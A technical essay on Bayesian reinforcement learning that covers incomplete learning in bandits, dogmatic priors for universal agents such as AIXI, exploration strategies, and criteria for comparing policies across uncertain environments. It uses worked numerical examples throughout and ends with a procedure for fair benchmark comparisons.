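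Jacko prefers results for given success rates to the Bayesian average, and two of the three reasons hold. The average covers all pairs of rates, although a practitioner usually cares about some more than others, and it depends on the prior. Both reasons apply equally to the value of learning. The third reason is that the calculation draws each outcome from the current belief instead of from fixed success rates, which Jacko thinks blurs the average's meaning. This is mistaken when the agent updates by Bayes' rule, because drawing outcomes from the belief then gives exactly the same average as drawing the success rates once from the prior and keeping them fixed.

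## Bayes-optimal policies that stop learning

With 20 steps, an agent that gives up a good action after one unlucky test has little time to correct the mistake. Even with infinitely many steps, a Bayes-optimal policy may permanently abandon the better action if the agent discounts later rewards. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. The agent updates correctly on everything it sees, but its belief may never settle on the truth.

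### Two failures and a permanent stop

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in the good environment and 0.2 in the bad one, and otherwise gives 0. The two environments are equally likely, the horizon is infinite, and $\gamma=0.9$. Under the prior, both actions have an expected reward of 0.5, so every fixed policy has a prior-expected value of 5.

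A failure of the risky action is four times as likely in the bad environment as in the good one. After one failure the good environment has probability 1/5, and after two it has probability 1/17. The expected reward of a third try is then

$$\tfrac{1}{17}\times0.8+\tfrac{16}{17}\times0.2=\tfrac{4}{17}\approx0.235,$$

which is about 0.26 less than the safe reward. At best, the try would reveal the environment. If the environment turned out to be good, the agent would gain 0.3 at every later step, which is worth $0.3\,(0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=2.7$ now. The try can therefore return at most $2.7/17\approx0.16$ on average, so the agent stops. (The actual return is only about 0.02, because one success would merely bring the belief back to 1/5.)

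Once the agent stops learning, it never resumes. The safe action gives the same reward in both environments, so the belief stays at 1/17, and with geometric discounting the agent faces the same decision at every later step. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves that stopping is permanent for an agent that chooses between a known option and an uncertain one. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, show that an agent that uses the known option once should keep using it under a broad class of discounting schemes, including finite horizons with equal weights. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves, for a model in continuous time, that under any policy the agent learns the truth only if it spends unlimited time on the risky option.

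The Bayes-optimal policy here is to use the risky action until failures outnumber successes by two. In the good environment, the first two tries both fail 4% of the time. Including cases where failures get two ahead later, the agent abandons the better action in 6.25% of runs. The table compares this policy with four others, using the standard formula for the time a random walk takes to reach a given level. Replanning starts with the risky action here, although the two actions are tied.

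| Policy | Value in good environment | Value in bad environment | Prior-expected value | Chance of abandoning the risky action in the good environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | Never tries it |
| Always risky | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0% |
| Replanning | 7.36 | 4.55 | 5.96 | 25% |
| Bayes-optimal | 7.86 | 4.17 | 6.02 | 6.25% |
| Stop when failures lead by three | 7.97 | 3.84 | 5.91 | 1.6% |

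In the good environment, the fixed policy that always plays the risky action beats the Bayes-optimal policy by 0.14. This advantage comes entirely from runs in which the Bayes-optimal agent has stopped playing the risky action or is about to stop. If the agent tolerated one more failure before stopping, it would stop much less often, but its expected value under the prior would fall by 0.11 because it would also play the risky action for longer in the bad environment.

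A more patient agent makes this mistake less often, but can still make it. At $\gamma=0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent stops when failures outnumber successes by three. At $\gamma=0.999$, it stops when they outnumber successes by five, which happens in about 0.1% of runs in the good environment. In the running example, an agent with $\gamma$ below 8/9 never takes the untried action, so it learns nothing even if the environment is good.

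### Four results on incomplete learning

Most theorems on this subject use the *Gittins index*, which Gittins and Jones introduced in 1974. An arm's index is the sure reward per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm at least once more. The risky action's index is 0.70 at the start, 0.54 after one failure and 0.35 after two, while its expected reward falls from 0.50 to 0.32 and then to 0.24. The difference is how much expected reward per step the agent will give up for information. The agent stops trying the risky action when its index drops below the safe reward of 0.5. With several arms, the agent plays the one with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, explains that this rule is optimal when the arms are independent.

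In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied the bandit problem to a seller who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. The seller has an infinite horizon, discounts future profits and observes only whether each customer buys. Rothschild proved that even an optimal seller may never find out which price is better. Two optimal sellers facing the same kind of customers can therefore settle on different prices.

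Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, allow any finite or countably infinite number of arms and rewards of any kind, not just success or failure. They assume that the arms are independent, that discounting is geometric, and that each arm belongs to one of finitely many types. Their central result is that any arm an optimal policy selects, at any time, has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. An agent that stays with one arm learns nothing more about the others. In the worked example, the probability that the risky arm remains optimal forever is 93.75% if it is good and zero if it is bad. Banks and Sundaram show that arms of better types are more likely to remain optimal forever if higher rewards are always evidence of better types, but that this can fail otherwise.

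Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof that covers both earlier results and does not require a finite list of types. They still assume discounting and that the agent's belief about an arm changes only when it plays that arm.

This last assumption matters. Suppose the agent knows that one arm succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but not which is which. A failure on either arm is then evidence that the other is better, so every step is informative and the agent can't stop learning. Jacko reports that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved complete learning in 1956 for a problem of this kind, even for an agent that always plays the arm with the higher expected reward.

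Whether the agent stops learning also depends on the discount factor. Kelly (1981) studied arms that succeed or fail with unknown probability and let the discount factor approach 1. Under a technical condition on the priors, the Gittins rule then reduces to playing the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaking ties in favour of the arm with more successes. Every arm that can fail eventually does, and the agent then returns to the others, so it plays each such arm infinitely often and learns which is best. For any fixed discount factor below 1, the earlier theorems still apply. Jacko uses Kelly's result to call incomplete learning under the Gittins rule a myth, but that is right only for the limiting rule.

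However, complete learning does not guarantee a high reward. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the least-failures rule plays the better arm five times per failure on average and the worse one 1.25 times. It therefore keeps playing the worse arm in a fifth of all steps and averages 0.68 per step instead of 0.8. Kelly described the optimal policy under discounting as starting close to the least-failures rule, gradually moving away from it, and finally playing one arm forever. The limiting rule never leaves the first of these stages, so the agent keeps gathering information that it never fully uses.

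### When the environment can change after the agent stops looking

In a bandit, more patience reduces the problem because the arms never change. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers a much wider class of environments, in which the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history. The agent's prior gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program can describe. The best-known Bayes-optimal agent of this kind is Hutter's AIXI, which no computer can run exactly.

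A policy $\pi$ is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $m$ of the class, its value catches up with the best possible value from the same history onwards:

$$V^*_m(h_t)-V^{\pi}_m(h_t)\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

where $h_t$ is the history that $\pi$ has produced by step $t$. In this theory, values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayes-optimal policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments. Leike gives a proof that starts with an environment where one action always pays 0.5 and the other leads on a long detour without reward. The detour takes up nearly all the discounted weight the agent has left. At $\gamma=0.9$, a detour of 44 steps uses up 99% of it.

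Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent took this detour infinitely often. Its expected return at the start of each detour would approach zero, and so would its estimate of that return, because a Bayesian agent learns to predict the returns of its own policy. But the agent's observations never contradict the true environment, so that environment's posterior probability never falls below its prior probability $w$. The agent must therefore value taking the 0.5 at $w/2$ or more. Eventually it would value the detour at less than that, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps choosing the detour, so it takes the detour only finitely often.

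A second environment is identical until the agent has taken its last detour, after which another detour would lead to a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it keeps collecting 0.5 and stays 0.5 below the optimum permanently. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

No finite amount of exploration would have been enough, since the change can come at any time. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore for long stretches infinitely often, even if it never finds anything.

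The result is less discouraging for finite MDPs in which the agent can always return to every state. Hutter showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal there if its effective horizon keeps growing, so that exploring everything takes up a vanishing share of it. Under geometric discounting the horizon stays fixed, and Leike notes that the guarantee then fails.

### The dogmatic prior

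In Orseau's proof, the agent explores for a time and then stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed priors under which the agent may never explore at all. For almost any policy, however poor, they can find a prior that makes it the only Bayes-optimal one. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, a small number $\varepsilon$, and an ordinary prior that gives every computable environment positive probability.
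2. Define a trap environment. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, observations and rewards have the same probabilities as under the ordinary prior. From the first deviation on, every reward is 0.
3. Form a new prior that gives the trap a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary prior the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Every computable environment still has positive probability.
4. Let the agent follow $\pi$ for a while. Both parts of the new prior predict what it sees equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their shares unchanged.
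5. Compare the agent's options. Deviating is worth 0 in the trap and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent keeps following $\pi$ even if it expects only 2% of the maximum reward from doing so. It deviates only when that expected reward is even closer to zero.

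In the running example, a much smaller trap is enough to stop the agent from testing. With 20 steps, staying safe earns 10 and testing earns 10.55. Suppose the agent assigns a 6% probability to a trap in which the first use of the untried action makes that reward and all later ones zero. Testing is then worth $0.94\times10.55\approx9.92$, so the agent stays safe. It never learns whether the trap exists and continues to assign it a 6% probability.

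Leike and Hutter deduce that for every computable policy there is a prior whose Bayes-optimal agent performs almost exactly as that policy does in every environment. The agent can do worse than one that acts at random. In Leike's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, while guessing would get half right. The threat concerns later rewards, so it does not affect an agent that cares only about the next one.

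Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite lifetime, under which all policies have the same value. It mixes each environment with versions of itself in which the action labels are scrambled in every possible way. In the running example, this amounts to tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to swap the two actions. Every policy then earns 0.3 per step on average, however much it learns, because the agent's observations don't help it predict the next coin toss.

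### Is the criterion at fault, or the prior?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", because the optimal behaviour depends on the choice of prior. Bayes-optimality is therefore not a reason to use a policy unless there is some independent reason to trust the prior. A dogmatic agent will not correct a bad prior, because it avoids exactly the actions that would supply the evidence.

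Comparing policies environment by environment doesn't rank them either. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Whenever two policies behave differently, some environment rewards the first for that difference and punishes the second. Optimality still depends on beliefs in more recent work on universal agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove that their agents converge to behaviour in which each responds almost optimally to its own subjective beliefs.

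The obvious reply is to rule out artificial priors. Leike agrees that the dogmatic prior should count as unnatural, but a general definition of a natural prior is hard to find. In 2010, Müller tried to derive one from how easily different universal computers can simulate each other, but the calculation required a stationary distribution over these computers, and none exists.

Defenders of Bayes-optimality can also point out that the agent's stated aim was to maximise expected discounted reward. In the worked example it does so, earning 1.02 more than any fixed policy. Someone who objects that it may lose 0.3 per step forever gives distant steps more weight than the agent's discounting does. At $\gamma=0.9$, step 50 has about 0.6% of the weight of the first step. If those steps matter, a higher discount factor would give them more weight. This argument is a good answer to the bandit theorems,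 at least where the prior fairly describes how environments arise. It does not justify the behaviour of an agent with a dogmatic prior, whose expected reward is high only under that prior.

A second defence is that trying everything is ruinous where mistakes are irreversible. Leike gives an example with two environments, one where the first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and the second to a reward of 1 forever, and another where these rewards are swapped. Whichever action the agent chooses, it gets 0 forever in one of the environments, and no later exploration can help.

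Asymptotic optimality is a poor standard in such cases because it compares the agent with the best policy from the present history onwards. After an irreversible disaster every policy earns 0, so even an agent that caused the disaster counts as optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent accounts for the possible disaster when choosing actions that could lead to it.

The dogmatic agent and the prudent one both avoid an action because it might have permanent consequences. Whether this is sensible depends on how likely the trap really is. An agent that avoids the action can't find that out, so the justification for its prior has to come from another source, such as the experience of others.

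### What more exploration repairs, and what it costs

Thompson sampling acts on an environment drawn from the current belief, so it never permanently rules out an action that is best in some plausible environment. In the worked example, it still tries the risky action with probability 1/17 per step after two failures, and if the environment is the good one, it eventually learns this. Its prior-expected value is about 5.81, compared with 6.02 for the Bayes-optimal policy. Complete learning therefore lowers the expected value by about 0.2, although Thompson sampling still beats every fixed policy.

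Leike proves a general version of the repair that holds for any countable class of environments. If the agent keeps each sampled environment long enough to carry out its plan, its expected distance from the optimum tends to zero in every environment with positive prior probability. The agent may still make infinitely many serious mistakes in a single run, provided they become less and less likely.

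The loss can be much higher than 0.2. Leike describes a bandit in which one arm gives a reward slightly below 1 in every environment, while one of the other arms gives exactly 1 and the rest give 0. Suppose there are 100 of these other arms and 100 steps, and the known arm gives 0.999. The Bayes-optimal agent plays the known arm throughout and earns 99.9. This is a fixed policy, so learning has no value. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms that give 0, on average, before it finds the one that gives 1, so it earns only about 50.

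Forced exploration gives the designer more control over how much reward the agent gives up to explore. Lattimore's BayesExp algorithm explores when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action. Each exploration phase lasts for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all of the discount weight on the future. According to Leike, the average gap between the algorithm's value and the optimal value tends to zero if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the elapsed time.

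The loss in prior-expected value can be very small if the exploration comes late. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove that for any tolerated loss, some policy stays within it and still lets the agent learn every parameter that the data can reveal. In the worked example, an agent could follow the Bayes-optimal policy for 50 steps and then switch to one that never stops testing. Even if the later policy did as badly as possible, the switch would lower the prior-expected value by at most $6\times0.9^{50}\approx0.03$. This loss is small mostly because of discounting. An agent that has reached step 50 with a belief of 1/17 still loses about 0.24 on average from one more test, after allowing for what the test might reveal.

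Postponing exploration does not protect an agent that cares about its whole future from irreversible mistakes. Leike shows that Thompson sampling's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of steps only under extra conditions, mainly that the agent can recover from its errors. In the running example with a possible trap and 20 steps, forcing one test at the start lowers the prior-expected value from 10 to 9.92 if the trap has a probability of 6%, and to about 5.3 if the probability is 50%.

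## Choosing a criterion when the comparisons disagree

An agent that explores more than the Bayes-optimal policy gives up some expected value under the prior to do better in certain environments. Whether that trade is good depends on how we score a policy across environments, and averaging over the prior is only one way.

There is no need to choose a criterion if one policy *Pareto-dominates* the other. By Grand-Clément's definition, this means it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. On Steimle's two routes, the learner dominates the fixed policy, so the learner does at least as well by every criterion below. In the running example, neither policy dominates the other.

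### Breaking the tie at nine steps

With nine steps, testing first earns 9 in the good environment and 4 in the bad one, while staying safe earns 4.5 in both. The *regret* of a policy in an environment is its shortfall from the best policy for that environment:

$$R_m(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_m(\pi')-V_m(\pi).$$

The best possible total is 9 in the good environment and 4.5 in the bad one, so testing has regrets of 0 and 0.5, and staying safe has regrets of 4.5 and 0. The table adds a third policy, which tosses a biased coin at the start and tests with probability 0.9.

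| Criterion | Stay safe | Test first | Test with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-expected value | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Worst-case value | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.05 |
| Value in the median environment | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.05 |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Staying safe has the best worst-case value, and the best median value because 90% of environments are bad. But it has by far the highest worst-case regret of the three policies.

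### The average and the worst case

The average is easiest to justify when the same policy will run in many environments. With 20 steps, testing earns less than staying safe in 90% of environments. But over 1,000 independent draws from the prior, its total lead averages 550 with a standard deviation of about 100, so testing almost certainly earns more overall. Designers of meta-learning systems and researchers on multi-model MDPs use this criterion. It doesn't account for how a policy's value varies between environments, and its reliability depends on the quality of the prior.

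An agent that acts in only one environment cannot offset a loss there with gains in others. People also tend to dislike unknown odds. Steimle cites a finding by Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt that patients are less likely to choose a treatment when its effects are ambiguous. Maximising the worst-case value suits such a decision maker because it guarantees at least that value in every environment on the list, whatever their probabilities. Research on "robust MDPs" uses this criterion, with applications in medicine and vehicle routing.

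The worst case also has a computational advantage. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider criteria that depend only on the distribution of a policy's value across environments and never penalise higher values. When the parameters of different states are independent and the transition probabilities are drawn once and stay fixed, the worst case and the best case are the only such criteria that satisfy a Bellman equation over physical states alone. If the probabilities are instead redrawn at every step, the average does too.

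With a single draw, one unknown probability can apply at several steps, so the average fails for the same reason as the prior-mean model in the survival example. The average needs a larger state, such as the Bayes-adaptive MDP's combination of physical state and belief.

The worst-case criterion scores a policy only by its value in the environment where it does worst. Suppose the running example has 1,000 steps and the good environment has a probability of 99%. Testing earns 1,000 in the good environment and 499.5 in the bad one, while staying safe earns 500 in both. An agent that maximises worst-case value stays safe, giving up 500 in 99% of cases to avoid losing 0.5 in the other 1%.

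Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that worst-case value cannot rank policies if the list includes an environment where all rewards are zero, because every policy then has a worst-case value of zero. They therefore use regret, which is zero for every policy in such an environment.

### Regret and the least favourable prior

Minimising worst-case regret protects the agent against missing a large opportunity as well as against direct loss. In the running example, a policy that tests with probability $q$ has regret $4.5(1-q)$ in the good environment and $0.5q$ in the bad one. Raising $q$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest at $q=0.9$, where both equal 0.45.

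No other policy does better. Under the 10% prior, an agent that knows its environment averages $0.1\times9+0.9\times4.5=4.95$, and no uninformed policy averages more than 4.5. Every uninformed policy therefore has an average regret of at least 0.45, so its regret is at least 0.45 in one of the two environments.

This argument works so well because 10% is the *least favourable prior*, the one under which even the best policy has the highest average regret. If the good environment has probability $p$, staying safe has an average regret of $4.5p$ and testing has $0.5(1-p)$. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the smaller:

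$$\min\{4.5p,\;0.5(1-p)\}.$$

The first expression rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they cross, at $p=0.1$. The prior at which the two policies tie is therefore the least favourable one for the agent. For a horizon of $T$ steps, this prior is $1/(T+1)$, the threshold above which testing is worthwhile. The agent should then test with probability $T/(T+1)$, and its regret is $T/(2(T+1))$.

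Kleine Buening and colleagues prove more generally that, for finitely many MDPs and a finite horizon, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the Bayes-optimal policy's average regret under the least favourable prior. They warn that a policy can be Bayes-optimal under that prior without minimising worst-case regret. In the example, staying safe and testing are both Bayes-optimal at the least favourable prior of 10%, but only the right mixture of them lowers the worst-case regret to 0.45.

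*Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) studies how to choose the best treatment after a randomised trial. It gives a theorem in which the Bayes rule under the least favourable prior is also minimax. This rule is deterministic except for ties, which the decision maker may break arbitrarily. In the running example, however, the outcome depends entirely on how the agent breaks the tie.

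For a bandit with two success-or-failure arms and $\gamma=0.9$, Kleine Buening and colleagues found numerically that the least favourable prior is about Beta(0.8,0.8) for each arm, which is close to uniform and gives the agent no reason to prefer either arm. In larger problems with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, they could only approximate the minimax policy. Across six priors, this approximation was still more robust than policies trained for the uniform prior or for the approximate least favourable one.

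Worst-case regret ignores probabilities, so with nine steps the agent tests 90% of the time even if only one environment in a million is good. The ranking of two policies can also depend on an option that neither uses. Suppose a third action pays 1 per step in the bad environment and 0 in the good one. The best possible total in the bad environment rises from 4.5 to 9, so the worst-case regret of testing the old action rises to 5, while that of staying safe remains 4.5. Staying safe now ranks higher, although both policies earn what they did before.

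Current machine learning research uses minimax regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to a set of possible MDPs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses it in training to prevent agents from learning an unintended goal that fits the training environments. The agent minimises its expected regret while an adversary chooses the distribution of training levels that maximises that regret.

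### Percentiles

A percentile criterion is a compromise between the average and the worst case. The decision maker chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and maximises the value $z$ that the policy reaches with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ under the prior. Setting $\epsilon=0.5$ maximises the median. The criterion suits someone who has to promise a result with a stated confidence but doesn't want one implausible environment to determine the policy. Delage and Mannor developed the approach for MDPs, and Steimle's experiments are based on their machine-repair problem.

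In the running example with nine steps, testing first is better only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.9, a value that nobody seeking a guarantee would choose. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because testing always loses 0.5 in the bad environment.

The percentile criterion does not account for how bad the excluded cases are. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a policy that earns 5 in 96% of environments and loses 1,000 in the other 4% ranks above one that always earns 4.9. *Conditional value at risk* instead averages over the worst 5% of cases, so the first policy scores −799 and the second 4.9. Neither criterion allows dynamic programming over physical states alone, according to Benyamine and colleagues, and optimising a percentile is NP-hard.

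### How much the choice matters in applied problems

Steimle compared these criteria for fixed policies on the machine-maintenance problem, this time with 100 models, and included a "rectangular" robust method, which is popular because it is fast. That method lets an adversary choose the worst model separately for every state, action and time step, so it guards against combinations that no single model contains. The table gives costs when the models differ most (a concentration of 10).

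| Policy | Cost in its worst model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-mean | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| Best average across models | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| Best worst case | 26.9 | 6.1 |
| Rectangular robust | 28.9 | 9.7 |

The first two rows are identical because averaging the models gave the same policy as averaging the values. The policy with the best worst case saved 2.2 in its worst model but cost more than the prior-mean policy in most of the others. At a concentration of 100, the prior-mean, best-average and best-worst-case policies were the same. The table omits the policy that minimises the largest regret because the search for it was far from a proven optimum when it reached its time limit.

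Steimle's second study is about when women with type 2 diabetes should start taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and when they should move to a higher dose. It uses 30 models of how cholesterol changes with age. In one of two settings, the prior-mean, average, percentile and worst-case criteria all led to the same treatment plan. In the other, the prior-mean plan differed from the rest only for 45-year-olds with very bad cholesterol.

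The rectangular method, which was designed for robustness, recommended much more aggressive treatment. When the models differed more, its largest regret was 102.3 quality-adjusted life years per 1,000 patients, compared with 27.5 for the prior-mean policy. The prior-mean policy was better in all 30 models.

Steimle and colleagues likewise found that the choice of criterion matters more as the models differ more. Their conclusion that the prior-mean policy can be quite robust is fair when the models are similar. But these studies again drew the uncertain probabilities independently, which favours the prior-mean policy. They also compared only fixed policies, so they do not show which criterion would justify learning.

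### When the prior is wrong

The tie at nine steps holds only if exactly 10% of environments are good. The table gives the average returns for other proportions.

| Good environments | Stay safe, 9 steps | Test first, 9 steps | Stay safe, 20 steps | Test first, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.25 | 10 | 10.025 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 10.55 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 11.6 |

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure the harm from a wrong prior by comparing the policy that is optimal for the assumed prior with the one that is optimal for the true distribution. With nine steps, an agent that assumes 5% stays safe and loses 0.5 on average if the true figure is 20%. If it instead assumes 20%, it tests and loses 0.25 on average if the true figure is 5%. Whatever the true proportion, testing loses at most 0.5 on average, but staying safe can lose up to 4.5. The agent that stays safe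 also sees nothing that could correct its prior, as with the dogmatic priors.

Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the prior affects learning algorithms. They gave each algorithm either the distribution that generated the test environments or an uninformative prior with a count of one for every transition. The table lists average discounted rewards on a version of the Chain task and on a five-by-five grid where moves can fail.

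| Algorithm | Chain, correct prior | Chain, uninformative prior | Grid, correct prior | Grid, uninformative prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 31.12 | 31.67 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| ε-greedy | 40.62 | 37.69 | 6.90 | 0.63 |
| Exploration bonus (BEB) | 41.72 | 38.34 | 6.76 | 0.29 |
| Tree search (BAMCP) | 35.56 | 33.87 | 6.43 | 0.51 |
| Merged samples (SBOSS) | 35.90 | 38.77 | 4.50 | 0.29 |
| Offline search (OPPS-DS) | 42.47 | 39.29 | 7.03 | 1.09 |

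On the grid, the uninformative prior brought every algorithm close to random behaviour. The agents could not learn enough to make up for the lost prior knowledge, so most of their original scores must have come from what they knew at the start. Among the learning algorithms in the table, the exploration-bonus algorithm fell from a close third to joint last. On the Chain task, SBOSS scored higher with the wrong prior and rose from fourth to second, although the leading scores are within each other's margins of error.

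The ε-greedy agent plans with its current estimate of the MDP and sometimes acts at random. With a correct prior, it did best when it never acted at random, which makes it essentially the replanning policy. It beat BAMCP, the tree search of Guez and colleagues, on the Chain task and scored slightly higher on the grid, although BAMCP had come first in its designers' own single-environment tests.

### A procedure for a fair test

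1. Fix the horizon and the discount factor before running anything. Otherwise an evaluator can choose the winner by choosing the horizon. In the running example staying safe leads by 0.05 at eight steps, and testing leads by 0.05 at ten. A warning sign is a ranking that flips when the horizon changes slightly or when total reward replaces discounted reward. Jacko found that conclusions from the small horizons common in academic papers do not carry over to the moderate ones common in practice.

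2. Draw many environments from the stated prior, and tune the algorithms on a separate set. This prevents a result about a few environments from passing as a result about the average. The mistake shows when removing a handful of environments changes the winner, or when scores drop on fresh draws. With 20 steps, it takes about 130 environments to bring the standard error down to half of testing's lead of 0.55. Castronovo and colleagues drew their environments at random but reported the best setting of each algorithm, which favours OPPS-DS, with 40 settings, over ε-greedy, with 11. If the environments are few enough to list, exact calculation with the prior weights is better than sampling.

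3. Run both policies in the same environments with common random numbers, meaning the same random draws for rewards and transitions. Without this, one policy may win because it received easier environments. To check, enter one policy twice under different names: any difference between the two scores is an error. Suppose the evaluator compares testing at the first step with testing at the second, over 20 steps. The true difference is 0.05. Bringing the standard error down to half of that takes 36 shared environments, or about 30,000 for each policy if the draws are separate. (Sharing doesn't help in a comparison with staying safe, which earns the same everywhere.)

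4. Report the average difference together with its distribution by environment, including the share of environments each policy wins and the largest regret. An average alone can hide a reversal. One should suspect this when the mean and the median rank the policies differently, or when the differences are much larger than their average, as they are in the running example at nine steps. If rewards or transitions are random, each environment needs several runs, because a single run mixes the effect of the environment with luck.

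5. Include the best fixed policy, or the best one that a serious search can find. Otherwise learning can get the credit for better planning. In the two-door example, a learner that takes the sure 0.1 seems to gain 0.1 over the prior-mean policy but gains nothing over the best fixed one. The mistake shows when the learner's lead disappears as the fixed policy improves. The only baseline without learning in the benchmark by Castronovo and colleagues acts at random, so their scores do not reveal the value of learning. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* shows why the baseline matters, since its fixed policies beat most of the learning algorithms it tested.

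6. Keep the policies as they are and repeat the test with environments from a shifted prior. This guards against mistaking a good match between the agent's prior and the test environments for a good policy. The sign is a ranking that changes after a shift no larger than the evaluator's own uncertainty about the prior. It also helps to report the prior at which the ranking changes. In the running example this is 10% good environments at nine steps and about 4.8% at 20 steps, so a prior of 10% that could be off by a few points settles the second comparison but not the first.
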